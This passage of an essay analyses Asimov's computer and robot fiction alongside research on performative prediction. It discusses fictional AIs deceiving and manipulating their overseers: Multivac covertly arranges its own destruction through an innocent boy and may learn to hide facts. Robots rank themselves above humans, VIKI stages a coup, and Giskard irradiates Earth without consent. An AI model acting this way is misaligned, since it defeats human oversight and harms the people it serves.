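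Gulliman wants to be the first Chairman to complete a term without a single murder anywhere on Earth. There were eight murders under his predecessor and five under the Chairman before that. If murders happen independently and eight are expected in a term, the chance of none is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 per cent. If five are expected, the chance is 0.7 per cent. Gulliman's best hope is that crime keeps falling, as forecast crime has dropped 8 per cent in about three weeks. If murders fell at that rate from eight a year, he could expect about four during his term, and his chance of none would rise to about 1.5 per cent.

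Gulliman concentrates on murder because the public does, and he cares much less about the other entries. The list includes at least 2,000 men who are likely to beat their wives, and he expects about 30 per cent of them to do it before anyone can stop them. That is 600 beatings in one day, or 219,000 in a year at the same rate, compared with eight murders. Multivac began forecasting wife-beating only five years earlier, and Gulliman expects the number to fall as men learn that somebody will know in advance.

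The system deters crime as well as leading to arrests. A generation has grown up knowing that officers reach the scene first and that anyone who completes a crime will certainly be punished, so fewer people intend to commit one. A reader quoted in *Isaac Asimov predicts the Internet*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, concludes that the system works because everyone believes it does. Officials therefore have a strong reason to hide its failures, since one well-known failure could encourage many other crimes.

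Gulliman's evidence of success also comes largely from Multivac. The 8 per cent fall is in the crimes it forecasts, not the crimes people commit. Even counting actual crimes would leave what Solove, in another TeachPrivacy essay, calls the preemptive intervention problem. Once officials act on a forecast, they can no longer see what would have happened without them. The Board would see 600 beatings whether all 2,000 men would otherwise have beaten their wives or only 800 would have. Officers would have prevented 1,400 beatings in the first case, but only 200 in the second, while troubling more than a thousand households for nothing. The Board could learn something from the cases its officers fail to reach, though these may differ from the rest.

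### The case of Joseph Manners

Othman has removed one entry from the list he gave Gulliman. The entry is for the destruction of Multivac, a crime nobody has attempted before, and it names Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore with a wife and two sons. Othman and his assistant, Rafe Leemy, first have Manners watched, and Multivac revises the probability of the crime as they act.

| What officials have done | Chance that the crime succeeds |
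|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12.3% |
| Watched Manners and confined him to his house | 17.3% |
| Arrested him | 22.4% |
| Ordered a search for his younger son | 19.6% |
| Found out where the son is going and sent men to catch him | Under 4% |

The increases puzzle Othman. Leemy suggests that Manners has accomplices who must now strike quickly, but Othman thinks accomplices would scatter, and Multivac has not named any. Under an interrogation method called Psychic Probing, Manners shows no sign of planning a crime.

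Othman sees his mistake when an officer reports that Joseph Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, has left the house. Nobody under eighteen has a separate file in Multivac. Ben's information is in his father's file, so a forecast about Ben appears under his father's name. The guards had orders to hold only Joseph, and one of them looked at Ben's papers and let him go.

Ben goes to Quimby's station to ask how he can help his father. He receives a card with instructions to take the expressway to Washington, pose as a courier for a Dr. Trumbull, walk into the interior of Multivac and pull down a small lever when a certain light turns red. He doesn't see what this has to do with his question, but he trusts Multivac completely. Two men seize him before he reaches the lever. Pulling it would have burned out enough circuits to require a month of repairs.

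Othman then works out that Multivac arranged these events. It picked the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like one of Trumbull's pages, the young messengers whom the guards let through. It reported a threat under a name that covered both father and son, expecting officials to arrest the father and the son to ask for help. Asimov includes another clue that Othman never mentions. Ben's parents had applied for tickets to his brother's ceremony, and Multivac gave the family's only ticket to Ben. He heard Hoch say in the stadium that afternoon that anyone with a problem could bring it to Multivac.

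Ben had asked how to help his father, Joseph, and the instructions on the card did help, indirectly. Because Ben followed them, officials learned the truth and released Joseph.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the event it predicts, as the public forecasts that Grunberg and Modigliani studied do. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that this influence can make a forecast come true or prevent it from coming true. A website's guess about what a visitor will like can make itself come true because it determines what the visitor sees. When drivers hear that a road is clear, they may all turn onto it and make the forecast wrong.

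Multivac's crime forecasts are meant to keep the predicted crimes from happening. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical parallel, in which doctors predict that a patient may develop a condition so that they can prevent it. Gulliman likewise asks for a study of whether Multivac could warn doctors about future cases of diabetes, tuberculosis and cancer, and the answer is favourable.

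A simple formula separates the danger from the response to it. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a crime if officials do nothing, *p*₁ the chance if they intervene, and *q* the chance that they will intervene. The overall chance is

*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀.

Suppose a man will certainly kill his partner unless officers intervene. They are 90 per cent likely to intervene, and if they do, the chance of murder falls to 5 per cent. The overall chance of murder is then 14.5 per cent. Another man may have a 14.5 per cent chance of killing someone, whatever anybody does. Both would appear on Gulliman's list with the same number, though officers can save a life only in the first case. Asimov never explains whether the numbers allow for intervention, and Gulliman doesn't ask.

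Intervention reduces the chance of most crimes, but in the Manners case it creates the risk. If officials leave Joseph alone, Ben has no reason to visit a booth, so *p*₀ is close to zero. The highest figure, 22.4 per cent, comes after Joseph's arrest and can stand for *p*₁. It is well below 100 because Ben still has to slip out, choose to ask Multivac and get past the guards. If *p*₁ was the same from the start, the first figure of 12.3 per cent implies that Multivac put the chance of an arrest at 12.3/22.4, or about 55 per cent. After the house arrest, that chance is 77 per cent. On this reconstruction, the probability of the crime rose because officials became more likely to do what the plot required.

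Othman would have been safer doing nothing. He comes close to saying so when he remarks that, with almost any other crime, he would let a probability of 12.3 per cent rise a little before acting, because it might fall on its own.

Othman could also have asked Multivac for two forecasts, one for arresting Manners and one for leaving him alone. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows why this helps, using an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few infections and a low one to many, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly tell the government that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements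 stay true whatever the government chooses. For Manners, the two forecasts would have been roughly 22 per cent with an arrest and zero without, and Othman would have sent his men home.

That depends on the forecaster giving honest answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) deals with experts who might use their forecasts to manipulate events, and offers a simple model of how a forecast can pull the true chance towards itself:

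new chance = *α* × forecast + (1 − *α*) × original chance.

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how strong the pull is. If *α* is one half and the original chance is zero, a forecast of 20 per cent raises the chance to 10 per cent. The forecast is still wrong, and its error could reveal the forecaster's influence. If *α* is 1, every forecast comes true, so no one could tell from a perfect record whether the forecaster was describing events or choosing them.

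*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 20 per cent chance, for example, happen about 20 per cent of the time. The paper proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that remain calibrated even though they shape events, but adds that these predictions may not be desirable. The numbers in the Manners case could all have been accurate, but they led officials to act in ways that caused harm.

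### An arrest without a charge

When an officer comes to arrest Joseph Manners, Joseph protests that the law allows arrest only for committing a crime, not for planning one. The officer takes him anyway and says he isn't allowed to discuss the reason. The family has already asked what Joseph is supposed to be planning, so that they can "fight it" or explain, but nobody tells them.

Othman's actions can be defended. Gulliman believes that losing Multivac even briefly would bring down the government and the economy and harm billions of people. A 12 per cent chance of that could justify holding one man for a day with compensation afterwards, which the family does receive. But at 22.4 per cent, the odds are still more than three to one that no attack will succeed. Even if one did, the forecast alone could not show that Joseph meant to carry it out.

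The secrecy is harder to defend because it also makes the mistake more dangerous. Ben walks into Multivac because he doesn't know what his father is accused of. If the officers had told the family that they suspected a plot to destroy the computer, he might have recognized that his card was an instruction to do that. Police often keep quiet to avoid warning a plotter, but Corrections normally warns people. Joseph's wife remembers a bank employee who was thinking of taking fifty thousand dollars until officials telephoned and told him to leave the money alone. She says they didn't keep such matters so quiet in those days.

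Officials also overlook a simpler protection, tighter security at Multivac's entrance, which would have stopped the attack without any arrests. In the two possible murders, they watch the victims as well as the suspects. Here the likely victim is Multivac, yet the guards let a boy into its interior because he says he has a message for Dr. Trumbull.

The forecast is also poor proof of a crime because Ben would have pulled the lever without intending harm, and crimes generally require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. Solove makes a similar point about Steven Spielberg's 2002 film *Minority Report*, in which psychics foresee a killing but not the state of mind behind it. Multivac supposedly knows people's thoughts, so it should have been able to report that Ben was innocent, but that would have ruined its plan.

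### "The Minority Report"

The film comes from "The Minority Report", a story by Philip K. Dick that appeared in *Fantastic Universe* in January 1956, two years before Asimov's. According to Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick had sent it to his agent in 1954, before Asimov had published any Multivac story. Wilson and Mescallado (2023) explain in *The Minority Report by Philip K. Dick* that the story's police agency, Precrime, relies on three "precogs", people who can see the future, and records and analyses their babble. John Anderton, the agency's founder and head, learns that he is going to commit murder.

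Each precog's visions produce a separate report, and Classics of Science Fiction's *The Minority Report by Philip K. Dick* (2023) notes that two of the three must agree before Precrime can convict. In Anderton's case, two reports predict a murder, but their agreement is misleading because they describe different sequences of events. Solove explains that one report has Anderton killing a general named Kaplan, who wants to discredit Precrime and seize power. Another accounts for Anderton reading this forecast and changing his mind. The third also accounts for that change and its consequences, and has him killing Kaplan after all. Anderton kills Kaplan to protect Precrime.

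Anderton can react to the forecast because he runs Precrime and sees its reports. Joseph Manners never learns what his forecast is, so he cannot reconsider or even properly deny it. Dick's system is harsher in other respects. Precrime routinely and legally detains people for murders they have not committed. Multivac's officers are supposed to prevent crimes and leave the would-be criminals unpunished, so Joseph's arrest breaks his society's rules.

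Writers often compare real crime forecasting to Dick's story, although the real forecasts are much less impressive. Futurism's *Minority Report* describes an investigation of Geolitica, software formerly called PredPol, in Plainfield, New Jersey. Journalists approached 38 police departments, but only Plainfield's provided information, and less than half a per cent of the predictions there were correct. Such predictions give no reason to arrest anybody, though the low rate does not by itself prove that the software was useless, because a patrol that deters a crime also makes the prediction look wrong.

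Solove relates the story to *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a man challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of a computer-generated risk score in sentencing him. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge because the judge had the final decision. Solove thinks the score was worse than Precrime in one way, because it was based on what other people had done, while the precogs see what the accused person will do. Multivac falls between the two, since it uses the person's own confessions but still has to infer the future from them.

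### What officials hide and what Multivac may learn to hide

Othman keeps the Manners case from Gulliman because he expects an elected politician to think of his own career and get in the way. He may be right about Gulliman, whose first thought on hearing of a crime worse than murder is that he may be the target. But Gulliman is the only person in the story who answers to voters, and he can't read the full report, so he has to trust Othman's selection. When the truth comes out, Othman tells him half of it, saying he had wanted to explore the matter before putting it on record.

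Othman then predicts that Multivac will learn to deceive. He says it will "hide certain facts, fail to record certain others", as he has just done with Gulliman. He considers the plot amateurish because Multivac could not override its instructions to report the chance of its own destruction, and the rising figures showed officials that they were on the wrong track. It also could not avoid keeping a copy of Ben's card. With practice it may overcome both limits, and then any instruction could contain a step towards its destruction without anybody knowing.

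The report was more than the leak he describes, because without it nobody would have arrested Joseph and Ben would never have asked for help. Multivac gave itself away afterwards by having to keep revising the number.

Othman also despairs too quickly. When he finally asks Multivac what it wants, it answers truthfully, as far as anyone can tell, whereas the Machines refuse to explain themselves. As long as Multivac keeps answering truthfully, officials could ask it whether each important instruction would help to destroy Multivac. They could also keep records that it cannot alter, and have people check any order that sends a stranger into its interior. These measures would not work for ever against a computer that learned to lie, but they would give people time to reduce their dependence on it.

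### "I want to die"

To test his theory, Othman types a question he says nobody has ever asked Multivac, about what it wants more than anything else. The story ends with the answer on a small card, "I want to die."

Othman has already said that Multivac is tired. For fifty years, he says, people have loaded their troubles onto it, asking it to absorb their secrets and their evil, and it has become so complicated that it reacts like a living thing. Asimov Reviews finds the most memorable part of the story to be a computer "saddled with the dark side of every human being". Othman's explanation fits Multivac's behaviour as well as its words, since it had tried to have itself destroyed before he asked what it wanted. But the tiredness is Othman's guess. The card gives no reason for Multivac's wish, and he assumed when he asked that Multivac had wishes.

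The favourable report on disease is also consistent with this. Multivac did that study itself while its plot was under way, and judged that it could take on the extra work. Gulliman had not asked whether it was willing to.

Readers can take the ending as a rebuke to the people who used Multivac. They brought it their troubles every day and never wondered what the work did to it, and Gulliman responds to its distress by asking whether it can be fixed. The rebuke is somewhat fair to him, because he was about to add everyone's illnesses to its load. It is less fair to the frightened people in Quimby's queue, who had no reason to suppose that a computer could suffer and did not choose to have it collect their secrets. Multivac itself had an innocent man arrested and was ready to let Ben bring disaster on everybody he knew.

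Asimov later tried gentler versions of the idea. In "Point of View" (*Boys' Life*, July 1975), Multivac keeps giving different answers to the same problem, and a boy suggests that it needs time to play, like a child who has worked all day. Asimov Reviews calls this a poor imitation of "Key Item", another Multivac story, and "Key Item" a poor imitation of "All the Troubles of the World". "Point of View" does at least offer a remedy, whereas nobody in "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) suggests letting Multivac rest, perhaps because the world cannot do without it even for a month.

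That dependence would be a danger even if Multivac had no feelings. A fire or an engineer's mistake could burn out the same circuits as Ben's lever. If the chance of such an accident were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40 per cent. Dividing the work among separate computers would reduce the danger, and people could do that without settling whether Multivac is alive. In Asimov's 1975 story, a character named Bakst destroys Multivac on purpose, but nobody in the 1958 story is prepared to lose it.

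The month of repairs also makes it unclear what Multivac expected the lever to do. Burning out those circuits would not have killed it permanently, because it has a corps of engineers and a complete stock of spare parts. It could have stayed dead only if the collapse Gulliman feared was so severe that nobody returned to repair it. Either Multivac was willing to accept that collapse or, as Othman believes, it was still an amateur and had planned badly.

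## How Asimov later limited, ended and extended the computers' rule

In "All the Troubles of the World", officials believe that the Earth cannot do without Multivac for even a month. But in "The Machine That Won the War" (*The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, October 1961), almost nobody notices that the Earth is fighting the last years of an interstellar war without Multivac's help.

### Three confessions

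The story takes place in Multivac's underground chambers just after Earth has defeated the Denebians. Crowds on the surface are cheering for the computer, and three men have slipped away from the celebration. John Henderson, the Chief Programmer, supplied Multivac with data. Max Jablonsky, the Chief Interpreter, kept it running and passed on its results. Lamar Swift, head of the Solar Federation, was supposed to use those results to direct the war.

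Henderson feels guilty and confesses first. He received figures on factories, supplies and trained men through a hundred smaller computers on Earth, the Moon, Mars and Titan. In the second half of the war these figures became worthless, because the civilian and military chiefs responsible for them were hiding failures and exaggerating successes to protect their positions. Earth had also lost its "Spy-warp", which left it without reliable data about the enemy. Henderson began by changing figures that were obviously impossible. When no disaster followed he changed more, and by the end he wrote down whatever numbers seemed necessary. He told nobody, because Swift would have had to replace him and because faith in Multivac was keeping up morale.

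Jablonsky had received three reports that somebody was using the Multivac Annex without permission, but he ignored them because he knew that Multivac was unreliable. His best technicians had left to work on computers in space, and he couldn't trust the new parts. So he adjusted the results by intuition, just as Henderson had adjusted the data. Swift then admits that he never relied much on their reports and tossed a coin when a decision was particularly hard. Asimov ends the story with the coin under Swift's hand and the question "Heads or tails, gentlemen?"

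In "The Evitable Conflict", Mackenzie's test for false data rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest. It would have been little use in Henderson's war, because most of the departments were lying in the same direction. Mackenzie also thought nobody could invent a set of falsehoods that agreed with one another, but Henderson had a computer, the Annex, prepare such a set to a pattern he had devised.

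This does not quite refute Mackenzie, because Multivac was out of order, and its failure to flag Henderson's figures doesn't show what a working computer would have done. It is more damaging to Mackenzie's argument that the man in charge of the data falsifies them himself, with good intentions, since Mackenzie imagines a saboteur slipping a lie past the staff.

Swift's coin tosses need not have lost Earth the war, because he used them only for the hardest decisions. A decision is often hard because the choices look about equally good, and then choosing at random does little harm. If ten decisions had each offered one right choice and one fatal one, by contrast, a coin would have got all ten right only about once in a thousand wars. A coin toss is also impossible to predict, which matters against an intelligent enemy. If the Denebians can defend only one of two bases and Swift picks his target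 with a coin, they will guard the wrong one half the time, however clever they are.

Swift never believed that the computer had taken the decision from him. He calls the responsibility a horror and says that not even Multivac could remove its weight, whereas Sarah Muller in "Franchise" is happy to leave it to Multivac. The public still believes in the computer. Technicians will restart it within about a week, because peace will bring problems of its own. None of the three men suggests telling anyone else what they have just told each other.

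### The Machines withdraw

The Machines of 1950 kept their power by making themselves indispensable, but they have given it up in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (*The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, May 1974; reprinted in *The Complete Robot*, 1982). The story takes place more than a century after Susan Calvin's death. Keith Harriman, director of research at U.S. Robots, tells a robot called George Ten that the Machines "phased themselves out" after solving the ecological problems that threatened society. They reasoned that if they stayed they would become a crutch, which would harm people and so break the First Law.

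Calvin had used a version of the same law to argue that the Machines must preserve themselves. Both conclusions could be right at different times. Depending on the Machines does less harm than losing them as long as people would starve or go to war without them, but it may do more harm once that danger has passed. But the Machines would first have had to make themselves dispensable, and Asimov never explains how the East, for example, learned to run its yeast industry without them.

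The reason for the withdrawal also vindicates the Society for Humanity's complaint that the Machines destroyed people's initiative. By Harriman's account, the Machines came to agree with the people whose careers they had ruined, if Calvin was right, though nobody in the 1974 story remarks on this.

Harriman's account comes from the company that built the Machines, a century after the events, and it doesn't fit the earlier story very well. The Machines' great achievement in the 1950 story was to balance the economy and end war, but in the 1974 story it was to rescue the environment, a worry much more typical of the 1970s.

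Harriman thinks the withdrawal was a mistake because it strengthened what Asimov called the Frankenstein complex, people's fear that any artificial being they make will turn on them. The most trusted robots in history had judged themselves harmful. Harriman also complains that people have since become afraid to change anything in nature and mistrust all scientific progress. The Machines had helped to invent a clean source of power, the proton micro-pile, and in his view nothing as useful has followed. He has robots to sell, so he is not neutral. If he is right, however, people became timid without the Machines, which had expected them to grow stronger.

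### How two robots become "human"

By Harriman's time, U.S. Robots is close to ruin. Robots are banned on Earth and no longer needed on the Moon, and the world government will close the company in two years. People object to robots partly because the Second Law makes them obey anybody, including children, criminals and fools. Harriman responds with the JG series, the "Georges", which learn to weigh people by age, sex, social position, intelligence and sense of responsibility before deciding whose orders to follow. Opponents reply that a robot has no right to rank people. Harriman gives up and secretly asks George Ten for a solution, which he promises to present as his own.

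George Ten works out a solution in conversation with an earlier model, George Nine, by asking when each of the Laws would be unnecessary. A robot that is cheap to replace doesn't need to protect itself. If it has only a few fixed responses, nobody needs to give it orders, and if those responses can never endanger people, it doesn't need the First Law either. Such a robot could have a brain weighing a gram or less. The result is a mechanical bird about five inches long that eats only one species of fruit fly. Officials are delighted and the company survives. Harriman tells himself that George Ten deserves no more credit than a slide rule.

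The two Georges then go into storage, where they whisper to each other a few syllables at a time. Their design requires them to obey the person most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge", regardless of outward form. George Ten asks George Nine which of the reasoning individuals he has met is superior in these respects, and George Nine answers, "You". They can tell a metal robot from a human being of flesh, but the need to disregard form is stronger. They conclude that they are human beings within the meaning of the Three Laws, and that they take priority over the other human beings. George Ten intended the robot birds as a first step, expecting that people who are used to them will one day accept robots like himself.

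In 1950, Calvin changed the First Law to protect humanity as a whole instead of each person, whereas the Georges keep the law's wording but change who counts as human. Harriman had wanted robots to use merit to decide which of several people to obey. He assumed they would compare only people, and he meant merit to affect the First Law only when every possible action would hurt somebody. He says that the most valuable robot must still destroy itself for the most useless human being. But he gave the robots a strong instruction to ignore physical form and only a weaker one to leave robots out of the comparison.

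Reger calls the ending uncharacteristically sinister for Asimov, who agreed that it was "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story". In an interview of October 1976, edited by Ingersoll (1987) as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*, he explained that somebody had asked him for the ultimate robot story. He could think of no way to write one except to get round the Laws and bring back the Frankenstein theme he had spent years attacking. Indignant fans wrote to complain. Asimov answered that he had thought of a dramatic story and "wasn't going to allow my own beliefs to get in the way".

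### Life under the last Multivac

In "The Life and Times of Multivac" (*The New York Times Magazine*, 5 January 1975), published eight months later, people end a computer's rule themselves. In an introduction that *The Best of Creative Computing* reprinted with the story, Asimov (1976) explained that arguments about man versus machine get lost in the emotions and side issues of the day. He therefore set the story several centuries ahead, in a world with few people and an immensely powerful machine.

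Catastrophes have killed nearly everybody. Computers saved the survivors, directed the recovery and kept improving their own designs until they merged into one Multivac. Five million people now live in comfort, widely scattered, among parks that robots keep green. Multivac has nearly a million outlets and commands millions of robots. People may spend their lives as they choose unless Multivac judges the choice "subtractive to human happiness".

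Multivac is also the only judge. The story opens with the trial of Simon Hines, who tried to smash an outlet. The trial has no prosecution or defence because Multivac already has the facts. The only human witness is Ronald Bakst, an old man who designs mathematical games, and he thinks a human court would have been quicker, less fair and crueller. Hines loses all his work permits for two years. Nobody in this world has to earn a living, so the punishment is to deprive him of something to do.

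Bakst once belonged to the Congress, fourteen self-appointed men and women who want to be rid of Multivac. Multivac lets them say whatever they like because it punishes only acts. Noreen, Bakst's companion for the past five years, leaves him because he testified, then returns after fifteen days as the Congress's messenger. Most of the story's argument takes place in their quarrel. Bakst says he had no choice, since Multivac knew everything anyway and silence would have made him an accessory. Noreen answers that Multivac would have suspended the sentence without a human witness. Bakst doubts that, because Hines had attacked Multivac itself, a graver offense than illegal parenthood or working without permission.

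They then argue about whether life is good. Bakst reminds her of the twentieth century and says that people now live long, securely and happily. "We live worthlessly now," she replies. She wants people to direct the robots, farms, mines and factories themselves, not to return to the past. When he asks how well they would do it, she says, "Well enough. Better, with practice." He says they can choose any work they like. She answers that they can as long as it is unimportant, and that Multivac can take even that away. She points out that his own work is drawing lines on paper.

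Noreen believes that any more help will "soften us to death", which is nearly the reason the Machines gave for withdrawing in the previous year's story. Multivac has a similar purpose but reaches the opposite conclusion. Bakst says that Multivac's ethics let nothing stand in the way of human happiness, and that nothing could make people happier than accepting Multivac. The terms "harm" and "happiness" are too vague to settle whether the Machines or Multivac are right.

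### Bakst's plan and the silence

Bakst has been planning to destroy Multivac for years. He left the Congress and gave evidence against Hines to win Multivac's trust, which he now uses to ask for a private interview. He brings a problem about combinations of genes. Multivac objects that a human cell has six billion genes, each with about fifty known variations, so just listing the combinations would take longer than the universe will last. The number of combinations would be about ten billion digits long. (A cell actually has six billion DNA letters and roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, but fifty variations of each gene would still give a number 34,000 digits long.) Bakst replies that a full list is unnecessary because some combinations are much more probable than others. Multivac devotes more and more of itself to the work, whose purpose, as the Congress later learns to its horror, is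 to breed a more contented humanity.

Bakst's other game concerns networks. He says he has shown that any network like Multivac has at least one place into which all the currents can funnel under certain conditions. If somebody interferes with that place, other parts overload and fail in turn until the whole network breaks down. This is not true of all networks. In a ring of stations, losing one doesn't cut off the others, because messages can go round the other way. But it can be true of a network under strain. Suppose ten lines can each carry 100 units and each is carrying 95. If one fails, the other nine have to carry about 106 each, and they fail too. At 80 units each, they would have carried about 89 and survived. Bakst says only that the gene problem distracts Multivac from guarding the spot, but such a huge calculation might well strain the network too.

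Bakst walks to the spot in Denver, accompanied by images of the fourteen members of the Congress, who still accuse him of treachery. Noreen objects that a distracted Multivac can still run the world, and that if it solves the problem, their slavery will be permanent. Bakst pulls a joint apart, and the computer's whispering noise stops and doesn't return. Robots in the distance keep working, and none comes for him. He announces that Multivac can't be rebuilt and that he has given everyone their freedom. When nobody speaks, he tells them, "You have talked of freedom. You have it!" Asimov's story ends with his question, "Isn't that what you want?"

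Publishers Weekly's *Isaac Asimov*, a review of his collected stories, takes the silence to mean that these dazed people aren't prepared for responsibility. That is plausible, since the Congress has only ever talked. But the silence lasts only a few moments, after a shock that would leave most people speechless, and the story ends before anyone has had time to fail. The robots are still working, so the farms and factories will not stop immediately.

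Bakst's question is also awkward because he asks it only after he has acted. Five million people have lost their judge, planner and protector because one man decided that they would be better off, and even his fourteen listeners had no vote. He kept the plan secret because people would have interfered, and Calvin explains the Machines' conduct in the same way. Asimov promises in his introduction to raise the question of man versus machine, but he doesn't answer it there.

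### "The Last Question" and the Zeroth Law

The computer's power grows almost without limit in "The Last Question" (*Science Fiction Quarterly*, November 1956), and nobody objects. In 2061, two drunken technicians bet five dollars on whether people can ever stop the universe from running down. They ask Multivac, which answers that it has insufficient data. Over trillions of years, people ask ever greater successors the same question and get the same reply. In the end the stars die, and human minds merge one by one with the last computer, which now exists outside space. It finally works out the answer and, with nobody left to tell, demonstrates it by saying "Let there be light!" Asimov said in 1986 that this story carried his predictions about robots to "the ultimate moment". The computer never gives an order, and its interests never conflict with humanity's, so the story avoids the problem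 found in all the other stories.

The problem returns in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), set thousands of years from now. The Spacers, long-lived people who rely heavily on robots, inhabit fifty old colony worlds. Two robots, Daneel Olivaw, who looks human, and Giskard Reventlov, who can read and alter minds, want to prevent the Spacers from destroying the Earth. The Three Laws hamper the robots, who may have to hurt one person to save billions. Daneel therefore proposes the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to injure humanity or, by failing to act, to let it come to harm.

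Daneel's wording is almost the same as Calvin's in 1950, with "robot" in place of "Machine" and "injure" in place of "harm". But Calvin was guessing at why the Machines behaved as they did, and her version replaced the First Law for four computers that had no contact with individual people. Daneel adopts the law for himself and adds an exception to the First Law, so a robot may now injure the person standing in front of it. The Machines had figures on the whole world economy, while Daneel and Giskard have to judge what is good for humanity from conversations, Giskard's glimpses of people's minds and a general idea of history.

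Their test comes at Three Mile Island, the site of a real nuclear accident in 1979, where two Spacers, Amadiro and Mandamus, have set up a device that will make the Earth radioactive. EBSCO's summary of the novel explains that the device acts on uranium and that Mandamus claims to favour the spread of Earth's people through space. The robots could stop him, but Giskard thinks Earth's people are too attached to their old world and would build a greater civilization if they had to leave it. According to TV Tropes' page on *Robots and Empire*, Giskard lets Mandamus use a setting that takes 150 years. Reger writes as if Daneel shared in the decision, but Giskard makes it and has to explain it to Daneel afterwards.

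Giskard's decision can be defended only because it takes effect slowly. In Asimov's earlier novels, Earth has about eight billion people, and moving that many in 150 years would mean carrying off about 146,000 a day. Deaths from old age and perhaps fewer births would reduce that number, but some people would surely be too poor or too frail to leave. Giskard takes Earth from its people without asking them, a far greater harm than that done by Calvin's Machines, which demoted a few engineers and closed an iodine plant.

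Giskard cannot be certain that he has done more good than harm, and the doubt destroys his brain. He has just enough time to pass his mental powers on to Daneel. Calvin had predicted something like this in "Evidence", where she says that a robot forced to kill a madman might go mad itself. The breakdown comes too late to be a safeguard, since Giskard has already acted and the Earth still becomes radioactive. It still shows that he found the question hard, and there is no sign that the Machines did.

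In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the Zeroth Law never worked well in practice. A robot can estimate an injury to a person, he says, but "Humanity is an abstraction." To solve this, he founded Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind, as a model for the whole galaxy. Humanity would then be a single being, and a robot could tell when it was hurt. Reger treats this shared consciousness as the natural conclusion of Asimov's lifelong preference for larger political units. It is also an extreme way to solve a problem of definition, since it changes people to fit the law.

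### A coup in Chicago

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, directed by Alex Proyas, a computer with an army of robots follows the same reasoning. In Chicago in 2035, U.S. Robotics is selling a new household robot, the NS-5, which receives updates from VIKI, the company's central computer. VIKI sees that people wage wars and poison the Earth although robots are supposed to keep them safe, and concludes that it must take control. "To protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed," it explains. The NS-5s destroy older robots that might defend their owners, order people indoors and attack those who resist.

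VIKI's premises are close to those that Calvin attributes to the Machines, but its methods differ greatly. The Machines take care not to hurt people's pride, while VIKI imposes a curfew that humiliates everybody at once and starts fighting. This is bad planning by VIKI's own principles, because a careful computer would want to prevent that fighting.

In the film Calvin helps to destroy VIKI, whereas in 1950 she finds the rule of the Machines wonderful. A robot named Sonny, who can disregard the Laws, understands VIKI's argument but rejects it because it seems too heartless. The detective Del Spooner distrusts robots for a similar reason. One of them pulled him from a sinking car and left a young girl to drown, because it put his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11. Harriman admits that his robots also "go by numbers" because finer judgments would take too long.

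The film's idea of one brain with many bodies is closer to "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) than to the Machines, which command nobody. In that story, U.S. Robots starts to build central computers that each control up to a thousand brainless robots by microwave. The robot hero, Andrew Martin, foresees a single brain with several billion bodies and calls the idea dangerous, with "all the eggs" in one basket.

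### What Asimov said outside his fiction

In the October 1976 interview, Asimov said he did not think robots would destroy their makers, because engineers would know to build in safeguards. But if machines ever became intelligent enough to replace people, he thought they should, since *Homo sapiens* had no "divine right to the top rung" and was doing a miserable job of looking after the Earth. He added that in thirty years it would be too late. This view went further than any of his stories about benevolent computers, because the Machines and Multivac rule for humanity's benefit and he was now speaking about the benefit of other forms of life.

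He had made a similar case in an essay that Hayadan's *The computer and the brain according to Asimov* dates very roughly to the same period. He argued that a brain is only a complicated arrangement of atoms, so a complicated enough computer should be able to do whatever a brain does. Size would not prevent this, because electrical signals could cross a computer 600 kilometres wide in a five-hundredth of a second. Such computers, he thought, might be kind as well as clever, and let people die out in peace or keep a few as pets. Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* quotes the line "Maybe it is time we were replaced."

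Hayadan compares this with an essay on personal computers from about fifteen years later and concludes that Asimov definitely changed his mind. In the later essay, Asimov described computers and people as different kinds of intelligence that would achieve more by working together. He said he could tell at once when a sentence sounded right but had no idea how he did it, and so could not program a computer to do it. Mackenzie's cotton buyers are in the same position. Asimov did change his forecast, but he still thought it conceivable that computers would one day have every human skill, though not in the foreseeable future. He also saw little point in building machines to do what people already do well.

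His other statements from the 1980s are about work. Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Predicts the Future in 1982* (2024) describes a television programme on New Year's Eve 1982 in which he expected computers to be "at the center of everything" and robots to take human jobs. In 1986 he described industrial robots as relieving people of dangerous and repetitive duties. In a 1988 conversation with the journalist Bill Moyers, excerpted by Brain Pickings (2014), he hoped that computers would take over work people should never have been doing and leave them free to learn. In a late interview he wished that people had designed their cities for the car from the start, and he drew from this a lesson for the arrival of computers. Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Describes How AI Will Liberate Humans & Their Creativity* (2025) objects that the cities people enjoy most today are old ones built for walking. He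 did not propose in any of these remarks that a computer should govern.

The stories don't follow a steady change of opinion either. The most hopeful of them, "The Last Question", came out between "Franchise" and "All the Troubles of the World". In two stories published within a single year, computers withdraw voluntarily in one and have to be tricked in the other. Asimov warned in a 1976 interview that authors don't always believe the point of their stories. When asked in the same interview whether Earth should surrender to a superior civilization, he recalled saying in 1938, with the Nazis in mind, that people should fight to the death. Nuclear weapons had since made him less sure, and he said that at different times "I might give different answers to the same question".

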